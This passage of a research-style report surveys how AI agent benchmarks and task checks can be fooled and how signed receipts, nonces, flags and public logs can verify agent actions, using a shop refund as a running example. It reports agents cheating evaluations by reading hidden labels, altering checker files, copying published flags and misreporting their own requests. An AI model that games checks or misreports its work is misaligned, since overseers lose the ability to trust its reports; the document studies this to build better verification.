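Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack on them again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a basic design in which the agent and the checker run together, so a patch can block one way of interfering but leaves the others available.

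Repairs worked better on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of vulnerable tasks fell below 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further attack. A stronger attacker might still find one, as BenchJack itself did on OSWorld after the April audit.

### Tests that a wrong solution can pass

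A check can also accept failed work when the agent is making an honest attempt. Many benchmarks for security patches, for example, run an input that used to crash the program and pass the patch if the crash no longer happens. A patch can stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, which leaves the underlying fault in place and breaks legitimate uses.

Researchers at Northwestern University measured the effect on 112 real bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash and whether it passed the tests that the software's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. If every patch that passed those tests also stopped the crash, the crash test accepted about 29 of every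 39 patches that failed the maintainers' tests, a false positive rate of roughly 74%.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for 11 agents on 213 tasks. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the crash, but only 45.3% of tasks also passed the remaining tests of security and correct behaviour. Checking only whether the crash stopped could also mislead someone choosing between agents, because four of them stopped between 96.2% and 98.1% of the crashes but solved between 42.3% and 59.2% of the tasks.

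Stricter tests can create false negatives. In the Northwestern study, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark scored it as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. The refund check has the same trade-off. Testing only for a new $40 refund would accept the kettle refund, but requiring exact wording in the "reason" field would reject correct refunds that phrased the reason differently.

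### Correct results from leaked answers

In other runs the result is correct and will pass even a thorough check, but the agent found the answer instead of working it out. One agent in the Northwestern study used web search to fetch the maintainers' fix within its first four tool calls. Another had the project's full change history and reproduced an earlier, related fix almost line by line. The researchers consider searching the history reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. The fault was in the benchmark, which left the answer in the history.

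*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a method for matching the records. Another found the task's public source files, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, and nobody could have told them apart by inspecting the submitted files.

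An agent that copies a leaked answer might have solved the task without it, so the leak doesn't always explain the success. To measure how much leaked answers matter, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave three small open models 135 questions under three conditions: with the normal material, with an added statement of the correct answer, and with the same statement containing a wrong answer. If the added statement helped only by giving the models more to read, the last two conditions would produce the same score. The models scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, though part of that difference may come from the wrong answer misleading them.

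Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. The larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points without leaked answers but trailed by 0.6 points with them, a difference too small to show that the ranking had reversed. Leaks are hard to detect after the fact. Luo and Peng tested a detector that looked for one document covering both the question and the model's answer. When they split the answer across two documents, the models still benefited, but the detector did worse than random guessing, with AUROCs of 0.38 and 0.14.

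For a single refund, the source of the agent's information usually doesn't matter as long as the shop has recorded the right refund. It matters to a company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score, because the next customer's answer won't be online. The agent's method also matters if the task includes rules about it. For example, the shop may require the agent to verify the customer's identity before paying, and the refund record may look the same whether or not it did. Dong and colleagues warn more generally that if a task prescribes a method, checking only the outcome will credit agents that used another.

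### Records that cannot settle the question

Sometimes a benchmark reports a success that nobody can confirm afterwards, because it did not save enough evidence. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* re-examines completed runs from five benchmarks. For each run, reviewers used a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success to judge whether the saved files supported a claim of success, contradicted it or left it undecided. Counting every undecided run as a failure gives the lowest success rate consistent with the evidence, and counting them all as successes gives the highest.

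| Benchmark | Reported success | Range the evidence supports | Undecided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| tau3-retail (shop service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks with security tests) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

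The AndroidWorld score may be accurate, since 61% lies within the range, but the sample was small (41 tasks) and the records of half the runs didn't include the phone's final state. The shop benchmark's records were nearly complete, and they contradicted the official score in 24 runs. Some of the benchmark's checks accepted runs in which a required action had failed or the data were inconsistent. The benchmark's name suggests that it belongs to the same family as tau2-bench, and Advani's study of false successes treated the verdicts of tau2-bench's state checks as correct. If those checks have similar faults, some of the runs that Advani counted as successes may also have been failures.

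Saving more evidence helps people find a checker's mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' audit of failed runs, removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one model judge and 13 by another, and roughly halved the number of wrongly rejected runs that either judge found. Dong and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the agent's actions, tool results, screenshots and state changes with each score.

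### Writing a check once and reusing it

A benchmark's developers can write a separate check for each task, but a shop with thousands of refund requests a day would need one check that works for all of them. Because the right order and item differ each time, the check would have to work out what is required from the request and the starting data.

Ning and colleagues tested whether programs written by language models can do this. For 48 tasks in four services, including the issue tracker Linear and the messaging service Slack, they had two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each write two checking programs per task. They then kept the instruction and the program the same but changed the starting data so that the correct result changed.

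In one task, the agent had to reassign a garden plot and leave its status unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the checking program and "Dormant" in the changed data. One program compared the final status with the starting status, so it worked in both cases. Another always required the status to be "Active", so on the changed data it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that changed it to "Active".

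Most programs avoided this error. Of Flash's 96 programs, 89 judged every test outcome correctly on the original data, and 83 of those 89 still did after the change. For Pro, the figures were 83 and 80. Writing new programs for the changed data did not clearly improve average accuracy, but it did help Pro in a harder test, which added an action that was correct for the old data and wrong for the new. In that test, 86 of Pro's 96 new programs judged every outcome correctly, compared with 79 of its reused ones.

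Ning and colleagues also compared Flash's programs with Flash acting as a grader. Both could query the service's data before and after the run. On 36 tasks involving collections, such as sets of files, the programs accepted 3.5% of failures and the grader accepted 31.7%. But the programs also accepted fewer successes, 77.8% compared with the grader's 98.6%. On runs that agents ended normally, the grader was more accurate overall.

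The programs took a median of 0.6 seconds, compared with 20.7 for the grader. Writing one program cost about as much as running the grader 10 to 12 times.

A wrong verdict can cause new errors if the agent keeps working after a rejection. Ning and colleagues let agents continue from saved points, with a program deciding when to accept the work. They tried 44 pairings of an agent's run with a program, each from two saved points. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 pairings where the program had made no errors on the changed data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had. In one case, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the result. The agent was told only that its work had not been accepted, so it moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the wrong result. In the refund example, a check that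 stored an old order number could make an agent issue a second, incorrect refund.

The agents did better without the program. Starting partway through a task and asked only to finish the original request, Flash did the work correctly in 20 of 22 cases and Pro in all 22. With the program deciding, Flash did so in 17 cases and Pro in 16.

A check can also fail when the starting data stay the same but agents have to work differently. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under strict security settings like those some companies use. On one task, the official check had passed 97% of runs under ordinary settings but passed none of 36 under the strict ones. The check required details that the task did not, a flaw that anyone testing it under ordinary settings would have had little reason to suspect. After the researchers widened the check to accept other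 valid solutions, 81% of the runs passed.

### Isolation, complete requirements and independent evidence

Zheng and colleagues studied 178 benchmark tasks in which agents had cheated, to measure how much isolation alone can achieve. They asked how many of the routes to cheating each of six common protections would have closed. The most effective protection was running the checker in a separate environment and passing it only the files the agent was supposed to submit. This removed 82% to 95% of the exposure to each of four problems: agents seeing hidden material, altering the checker's files, slipping in extra files, or supplying the score themselves. Blocking internet access removed only about 2% of the exposure, because most of the cheating relied on material already in the agent's environment.

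None of the six protections helped when the checker treated its own failure as a pass. For example, if the refund check can't reach the database, it may find no forbidden changes and report success. It should return "unknown" instead. Isolation also can't fix incomplete requirements. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a proof checker ran in a separate environment, but the agent was allowed to submit settings with its proof, and those settings turned off part of the checking. A complete specification would have limited what the submission could contain.

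The requirements for the refund have to specify the order, the item, the amount, where the money goes and which changes are not allowed. Someone should then test the check against plausible mistakes, such as a refund for the kettle, two refunds for the lamp or an old refund with no new one. They should also test that it accepts a correct refund issued in an unusual way. Otherwise, the shop could reduce false positives just by making the check reject more refunds, including correct ones.

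The evidence also has to come from somewhere the agent can't alter. Zheng and colleagues tested this with BenchShield, a system that used records kept by the software that ran the benchmark. They gave it 144 runs, some honest and some in which the agent had cheated. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right about 121 of them (96%), and it never certified a cheating run as clean. A language model that read only the agent's transcript, the task and the score was right 36% of the time. Calling every run honest would have been right 58% of the time, so some of the gap may reflect a poor choice of detector. But a transcript leaves out which files reached the checker and where the score came from, so even a better model couldn't recover those facts from it.

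A shop is well placed to meet these conditions for its own refunds because it can run the check on its own database, where an outside agent can't access the program. The customer and the operator would then see only the result, and unless the shop seals it, neither can prove to anyone else that it came from the shop.

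## An API that signs each successful response

A website can attach a seal to every successful response so that an agent can prove it used the site. Shoffner describes an experiment with such a site in *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*. Shoffner is an infrastructure engineer whose company, Clocktower and Associates, audits websites for how well agents can use them.

In the experiment, 78 agents had to find an API on the company's website and use it to format a piece of JSON, a common text format for data. Shoffner told them to report the raw response and every request they had made, and not to format the JSON themselves. The site published more about the API in some rounds than in others.

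| What the site published | Unaided successes |
|---|---|
| A full machine-readable description of its services | 16 of 16 |
| A description that left out this API | 11 of 16 |
| Nothing, with the API at an easily guessed address | 7 of 8 |
| Nothing, with the API at an unusual address | 0 of 8 |
| One documentation page written for people | 6 of 8 |

The agents' reports were unreliable. One listed a single request, although finding the API and then calling it takes at least two. When the API was at the unusual address, five of the eight agents reported that the site had no such API.

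Shoffner therefore graded the runs by a code that the server attached to each successful response:

code = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, data + server time)

HMAC-SHA256 is a message authentication code built on a standard hash function. The key was in the website's hosting settings, where the agents couldn't reach it. Anyone could send data, a time and a code to a public address on the site and learn whether they matched. For each claimed success, Shoffner made three checks:

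1. The site must confirm that the code is valid for the data and time.
2. The time must fall within that round of the experiment, so that an agent can't reuse a response from an earlier round.
3. No other run may have submitted the same code, so that several agents can't share one success.

Shoffner counted 53 successes, all with valid codes and times in the right window, but gives no separate result for the third check. The perfect score is less informative than it looks because a run needed a valid code to count as a verified success. The number of claims the checks rejected would be more useful, but Shoffner says only that they caught less fabrication than expected, since most agents that failed admitted it.

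The code also confirmed a success that a stricter reading of the report would have missed. An agent had copied the response with its line breaks in the wrong form, which made the JSON invalid. Shoffner checked the agent's code against the "canonical data", presumably the correct output, and it matched. This check required the exact text that the server had sealed, which Shoffner could supply. If an agent garbled a refund confirmation containing a new reference number, only someone with the shop's records could supply the original text.

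This is one developer's blog post about one simple task, and Shoffner doesn't report any agent trying to cheat. The table covers only 56 runs and 40 successes, which leaves 22 agents and 13 successes in the totals unexplained. The word "unaided" suggests that the other agents had help, but Shoffner doesn't say so. Shoffner also has a business interest in showing that agents do better on well-described sites.

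### What a valid code leaves open

If the key is secret, a valid code proves that the server produced these data at that time, but not that the agent asked for the right thing. None of the three checks compares the data with the task, so an agent that sent the API empty JSON could pass them all. Adding a fourth check that compares the data with the expected output would fix this.

The code also doesn't show how the agent found the API, which was what the experiment measured. In an early version, one agent read the experiment's source code on the local machine and found the API's new address there. It didn't try the address because it decided that it wasn't in use yet. If it had tried, the API's response would have carried a genuine code. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies such leaks as "acquired" contamination, meaning the agent gets the answers during the test through search, tools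 or files. Shoffner afterwards started every agent in an empty directory.

The code also doesn't identify the agent that made the call. Suppose one agent saves its response in a shared file and another copies it. If both submit it, the third check detects the duplicate but doesn't show which agent did the work. If the first agent crashes before reporting, the second passes all three checks.

The third check can also reject honest work. The same key, data and time always produce the same code, so two agents that format the same JSON at the same recorded time will submit identical codes. How often this happens depends on the precision of the server's clock, which Shoffner doesn't state. If 16 agents make their calls at random moments within one minute, the chance that at least two share a timestamp is about 89% if the clock records whole seconds and 0.2% if it records milliseconds.

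Public-key signatures can have the same problem. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which two calls with identical details produce identical signatures, and lists this as a known limitation.

### A fresh challenge for each run

A random number, or challenge, can tie each response to one run:

1. The tester generates a long random number and notes which run it belongs to.
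2. The agent receives the number with its task and includes it in the call.
3. The server copies the number into the response and computes the code over the data, the time and the number.
4. The tester accepts the run only if the code is valid and the number is the one issued for that run.

An agent can't submit another agent's response, because that response contains the wrong number and changing the number would invalidate the code. Two honest agents no longer receive the same code, even if their responses are otherwise identical. The number must be unpredictable, or an agent could collect responses in advance for later runs. An agent could still give its number to a second agent and have that one make the call, so the tester has to keep the agents apart.

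Cryptographers call such a number a nonce. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, describe nonces as the usual way to show that an attestation is fresh. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, compares nonces with timestamps in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Nonces don't need the roughly synchronized clocks that timestamps do, but they require an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to keep a record of which ones it issued. In a test of agents, the extra exchange adds little overhead because the nonce can be sent with the task.

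A fresh nonce doesn't show that the fact in the response is recent, as the IETF document warns. Suppose the shop refunded a lamp last week and an agent asks for the refund's status today. The reply will contain today's challenge, a valid code and the word "refunded", although the agent did nothing to obtain the refund. The sealed data must therefore include the date of the refund.

Sealing the request along with the response ties the two together. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) uses this to stop a relay between an agent and its model provider from altering the tool calls in the model's replies. The provider's side signs

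b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the tool calls in the response. H is a hash function, and κ first puts its input into a standard form so that harmless reformatting doesn't change the hash. With a similar seal, nobody could present the shop's reply to a question about the kettle as its reply to one about the lamp.

### A shared secret or a public key

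Shoffner calls the code a signature. This usage is common. Backman uses "signature" for both authentication codes and public-key signatures in a draft of the web standard for signing messages, but the two differ in who can check them.

Only someone with the secret key can check an authentication code, which is why Shoffner's site needed a public address for verification. Anyone who uses that address relies on the site's operator to keep it online, to have kept the old key and to answer honestly. If a shop used this method and later denied a refund, the customer would have to ask the shop to verify its own receipt. In Shoffner's experiment, the person who ran the test also controlled the site and its key, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

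With a public-key signature, the customer can check the receipt without contacting the shop, and the shop can't easily disown it without claiming that someone stole its private key. A site that wants to switch can follow the IETF standard, which has worked examples of a response signed with a public-key method and a request protected by HMAC-SHA256.

Public keys don't prevent replay. As xkumakichi points out, anyone who holds a signed receipt can present it again, so the challenge is still necessary. Old keys also need to remain available. Receipts in xkumakichi's format don't identify the key that signed them, and they can become impossible to verify once the signer removes that key from its published list.

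Model providers already sign some of their output, but mainly for their own use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its API can recognize it when a developer sends it back. Google does the same for Gemini 3, and its API rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider check that its earlier output is intact, but they don't let an outsider verify where the text came from.

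### Secret flags

A simpler method, common in security tests, uses a secret string called a flag instead of signatures. The tester puts the flag where the agent should be able to get it only by completing the task. On the platform described in Dreadnode's *Verification*, the agent writes the flag to a file, and a program compares it with the expected value or with a hash of that value. Using the hash lets a developer publish the task without publishing the flag.

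A flag is the same string however the agent obtained it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, at 240 hacking challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The records showed an attack for 72.9% of them, and people confirmed that the agent had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag.

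Generating a new flag for each run would stop agents from submitting copied or memorized flags, but these made up only 17 of the unsupported flags. In 151 cases, the challenge exposed the flag where the agent could read it without carrying out the intended attack. These counts rely on labels assigned by language models. Security researchers relabelled a sample of 92 records and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solutions and 86.7% of those for cases without a demonstrated attack.

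*ExploitGym* (2026) generates a new flag for each target and keeps it where only unauthorized code can read it. It treats the flag as necessary but not sufficient for success, so a model judge also reads the run to check whether the agent attacked the intended weakness.

The method fails if the string isn't secret. Davidovich and colleagues found a task in which the agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens, but the check looked only for the correct number. Thirteen runs passed by submitting that number, which didn't show that the agents had counted anything.

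A shop could show a flag after each refund, but the same flag would appear whether the agent refunded the lamp or the kettle. To make the flag specific to one item, the shop would have to check the refund record before showing the flag. Signing the record itself would then be more useful.

### Receipts from the agent's own runtime

If the website signs nothing, the agent's runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, can sign a receipt for each call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which each receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and some key facts. The runtime adds an HMAC made with a key that the model never sees. A program then compares the model's reply with the receipts. If an agent says it refunded $40 but there is no receipt for a refund call, the program flags the claim.

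Basu tested this method on 1,200 responses with inserted errors and 600 clean ones. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six error types, which were equally common, average 87%. Real errors may be harder to detect than inserted ones.

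The published formula for the code also omits the number of results and the key facts, although Basu says that changing the number would invalidate the code. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change "3 results" to "5 results" undetected, unless the program also checked the original output against its hash.

If the signing key is kept in the same process as the agent, compromised code there could use it to forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing to a separate program that all tool calls pass through. In 40 test calls, the program correctly distinguished successes, failures, calls that the tool rejected before starting, and crashes partway through. Calls that bypass the program leave no receipt.

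Matching receipts to prose was harder. In 60 live runs, Maxwell's system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies, partly because it didn't recognize the names of some tools.

These receipts are useful to an operator that wants to catch its own agent's mistakes. They are much weaker evidence for a shop that pays the operator per refund, because the operator controls both the runtime and the key. xkumakichi suggests a second signature from the party that delegated the task, but notes that this adds little if the same operator controls both signers, and that two signers can collude. Even if the operator is honest, its runtime receives only the tool's reply, so a server that falsely reports success will produce a validly signed false receipt, as Maxwell acknowledges. To prevent the operator from forging receipts, a party outside its control has to sign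 them, such as the service that the agent called.

### Why a refund is harder to seal

Shoffner's task was unusually easy to certify because it took only one correct call, whereas a customer's request may need several actions. The formatted JSON was both the result and the evidence, and the server that produced it also sealed it. Nothing that happened later could undo the success. A shop may accept a refund request immediately but send the money days later. If it seals "refund accepted" and the payment then fails, the seal is still valid. The shop therefore has to confirm that the payment went through before it issues a receipt for a completed refund.

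The right output was also the same for every agent in a given test, so a program could compare it with a stored copy. But someone must compare each refund receipt with the customer's request, because the right refund depends on what the customer asked for.

Repeating the call was harmless in Shoffner's experiment, but repeating a refund request can cost the shop money. Suppose the shop issues the refund and the connection fails before the agent receives the response. The agent tries again, and the shop sends another $40. The two receipts have different reference numbers, so both are valid and unique. The challenge can also help here if the shop treats a second request with the same challenge as a repeat and returns the original receipt.

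A shop would also need to sign refusals. Shoffner's server signed only successes, so an agent could claim that no API existed without having to prove it. Similarly, an agent could tell a customer that the shop had refused the refund when the agent had never requested it. If the shop signed its refusals, the customer could demand to see the signed refusal. xkumakichi's format allows for this because it records failed calls as well as successful ones.

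## Receipts signed by the called service and kept in a public log

Even if the shop signs every refund receipt, the receipt usually reaches the customer through the agent. The agent's operator may be unable to forge the shop's signature, but it can still discard a receipt and show the customer only its own log. It could, for example, hide a $120 refund when the customer asked for $40. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that the agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it where the owner can find it without the operator's help.

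Sello allows for a dishonest operator that controls the agent, its logs and its network connection. It assumes that the operator has neither the service's signing key nor the owner's private key, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. In the refund example, the customer is the owner, an outside company is the operator and the shop is the service.

### One refund, from the token to the log

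The customer starts with a pair of encryption keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. An issuer that the shop trusts puts the public key into an authorization token, a signed credential that lets the agent act for the customer. The refund then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent calls the shop's refund service and presents the token.
2. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the token, then makes the refund or refuses it.
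3. The shop writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, a status (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the public key from the token.
5. It adds a hash of the token and the address of a public log, and signs everything with its own private key.
6. It sends the signed receipt to the log, which returns a proof that the receipt is there.

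The customer has a copy of the token, so they can compute the same hash and search the log for it. For each receipt they find, they check the log's proof, look up the shop's public key in a registry, check the signature and decrypt the contents.

With only these fields, the customer would learn that a call had succeeded, but not that the shop had refunded the lamp. If the operator hands over the agent's request, the customer can hash it and check it against the hash in the receipt. Without the request, the customer could try hashing likely ones, one for the lamp and one for the kettle, but couldn't guess a response that contains a new reference number. Sello lets a service add its own fields, so a shop could include the order, item and amount.

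### Why the design needs all four properties

Figuera requires such a system to have four properties, each of which blocks a different failure: the called service signs the receipt, encrypts it to the owner, and publishes it to a public log, and the owner can search that log.

An operator that held the signing key could forge these receipts, just as it can forge receipts from its own runtime. If the shop didn't encrypt the receipts, anyone could read the customer's dealings in the public log. The encryption key has to come from the signed token. Otherwise, the agent could give the shop the operator's key, and the customer couldn't read the receipt.

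If the shop kept the receipts on its own server, it could later delete or replace them. If customers couldn't search the log themselves, they would again depend on the operator to pass on the receipts.

Even when an entry is encrypted, anyone can see which service signed it and the hash of the token it belongs to. Every service the agent calls receives the token, so the shop could look up which other services the customer's agent had used, and when.

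### How the log exposes a change

The log is a list to which its operator can only add, with a structure called a Merkle tree built over it. The operator hashes every receipt, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. In simplified form, for four receipts r₁ to r₄:

root = H( H( H(r₁), H(r₂) ), H( H(r₃), H(r₄) ) )

Suppose r₃ is the refund receipt. To prove that the tree contains it, the log supplies two values, H(r₄) and H( H(r₁), H(r₂) ). The customer hashes r₃, combines the result with each of those values in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. A log with a million receipts supplies only about 20 hashes for each proof.

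Suppose the shop later regrets the refund, signs a new receipt with the status "denied" and persuades the log's operator to replace r₃ with it. This changes the root, but independent witnesses have already signed the old one, so the operator can't make the swap without their noticing.

The log also helps if someone steals the shop's signing key. Suppose a thief takes the key on 3 March, the shop revokes it on 10 March, and on 12 March the thief signs a false receipt dated 1 March. Sello rejects this receipt because it goes by the time at which the log added the entry, which the thief can't control, and rejects any receipt added at or after the moment of revocation. Customers who relied on the date in the receipt would accept it.

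Under this rule, customers still accept false receipts that the thief published between 3 and 10 March. The shop could set the revocation time back to 3 March, but customers would then reject that week's genuine receipts too. A genuine receipt that the shop signed just before the revocation also fails if it reaches the log afterwards. Customers may keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so some will go on trusting a revoked key for that long.

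### What the benchmarks measured

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check. At these speeds, a customer could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. A receipt is 467 bytes whatever the size of the request, because it contains only hashes of the request and response. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half of one processor core to create receipts, and would publish about 40 gigabytes of them a day.

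These results show that cryptography is not the obstacle, but not that the whole system works, because the log was a stand-in running inside the same program. Figuera did not measure how long a real log takes to accept a receipt. He suggests that services answer the agent first and publish the receipt in the background. That keeps the call fast, but if publication fails, the customer has a refund and no receipt.

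Searching the log is a bigger uncertainty. Sello's reference log is Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures. Rekor does not index the token's hash, so it may need extra software before customers can search it for receipts.

### Who holds the signing key

Most agent software has no independent signer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, the runtime was the only party writing the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log that the runtime wrote.

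They then tested what a seal adds when the runtime controls it. They gave the coding agent aider a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. They made aider omit a model reply from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because aider had falsified the record before sealing it.

Dai and colleagues detected nearly all such changes by logging the traffic between the runtime and the model outside the runtime, then comparing that log with the runtime's own record. On runs with GPT-5.5, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, another coding agent, had omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs, although no one had tampered with it. The researchers controlled the separate log in these tests, but an operator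 that ran both the runtime and the log could falsify both records.

| Who holds the key | Example | What the key holder can fabricate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | xkumakichi's receipts | A refund call that never happened, with any result |
| The operator's runtime or gateway | Basu's tool receipts | The same, although the model can't do it alone |
| The AI vendor | The Crovia Seal | Text that its model never wrote |
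| The called service | Sello | A refund that it never made, but not another service's receipt |

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes such a gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools. Its basic receipt records whether the proxy allowed a call. For the refund, "allow" means only that the request could go ahead. The proxy can also list its evidence and name an outside authority for each item, but Farley warns that the name alone proves nothing. A reader should count an item as independent evidence only if the named authority signed it with its own key, and the reader got that key elsewhere and knows that the proxy's owner doesn't control that key.

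*The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) describes a seal in which the issuer of an AI output, such as the company that runs the model, signs hashes of the model's input and output, along with the model's identity, its settings and the time. The seal could prove that the model wrote "I have refunded $40", and would reveal if an operator had edited the message. En Nakhai calls it "a receipt, not a verdict", and it would not prove that the refund happened.

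In the Crovia Seal, unlike in Sello, each issuer numbers its seals in sequence, so a missing number reveals a missing seal. But the sequence covers all of an issuer's users, so a single user would see gaps between their own seals unless the issuer also published the seals in between.

Figuera compared Sello with seven similar projects and concluded that the called service does not sign in any of them. This is doubtful for one project, Signet, because Figuera also says that its tool server has had its own key and signed its responses since version 0.4. Figuera doesn't explain the discrepancy, but may have discounted Signet's signatures because an operator can run its own tool server.

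### Tying one call to an earlier answer

A Sello receipt covers a single call, but in a longer task the right value for one call may depend on what another company's server returned earlier. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAUTH, a system designed for such cases. PAUTH runs before an action takes place, so it can stop a wrong payment instead of only recording it.

In their example, the user's task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it. At Chase, a language model translates the task into a short program, from which ordinary code derives the one transfer that Chase should expect:

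Chase.transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4), provided that Citi.getBalance(user) > 1000

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a signed envelope that pairs the value, $1,200, with the expression that produced it, Citi.getBalance(user). The agent then asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and that 300 equals 1,200/4, and accepts. If the agent asks to transfer $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user to approve the payment.

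A customer could use this to say "refund the lamp once the carrier has returned it to the shop". The carrier would sign the parcel's status. The shop would refund only if a genuine envelope showed that the parcel had arrived, so the agent couldn't invent the delivery.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAUTH on 100 ordinary tasks and on 634 calls with a wrong value, a wrong tool or a skipped condition. It accepted every ordinary task and asked the user about every wrong call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, so asking the user to approve every call would have been a burden.

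The language model's translation is the only step that isn't deterministic. If a model can't produce a valid program, the server authorizes nothing and asks the user. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well PAUTH handles vague requests. Every server also needs access to a language model and receives the full text of the task. PAUTH relies on each server to provide correct data, because Chase can't tell if Citi signs the wrong balance. PAUTH checks only the calls that an agent makes, so it doesn't detect an agent that never requests the refund.

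### Receipts that never appear

The harm from a missing receipt depends on what the customer wants to prove. A customer checking whether the shop refunded the lamp can get a false negative, because a real refund lacks proof. A missing receipt can also hide an unwanted action, causing a false positive when the customer checks whether the agent did only what they asked.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* why the second question is harder. An agent that refunds only the lamp leaves the customer with the same receipts as one that also buys something from a website that issues no receipts. Any rule based only on those receipts must give the same result in both cases, so it can't certify that the agent did nothing else without being wrong in the second. Better signatures don't help, because the receipts are genuine in both cases. However, a single receipt for an unwanted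 action is enough to contradict the claim that the agent did nothing else.

Zhao proposes an independent record that every relevant action has to pass through. If the shop issued a receipt for every refund on the order, the customer could use the receipts to rule out a second refund there, as the state check does with the shop's data. The receipts would still not cover what the agent did on other websites.

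Receipts can also exist without reaching the customer. A log's proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every match. If 20 receipts match and the log returns 10, all 10 pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the customer could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. The first version of Sello includes none of these remedies.

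An agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts, and an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Figuera tentatively proposes that certain services publish a short message every few seconds during a session, so that missing messages would suggest interference. The operator could block those messages too, and Figuera has not built this part.

Deciding in advance which receipts should exist also helps. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the evidence behind agent evaluations, commits to a set of expected records before the run. On 30 transactions, it could distinguish complete evidence from evidence with a missing final record or with records whose private contents were unavailable. A customer who had listed a refund receipt and a return-label receipt beforehand would notice if either was missing, but the list wouldn't reveal an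 extra purchase.

### A service that signs something false

The shop can deliberately, or because of a software fault, sign a receipt for a refund it never made. Sello can't detect this from one receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from different services, since a real action often involves several, and a dishonest shop can't sign for the others.

This would probably not work for the refund. The agent calls only the shop, and the shop instructs its payment company. The payment company never receives the agent's token, so it has no reason to issue a Sello receipt. The customer would have to check their card statement instead.

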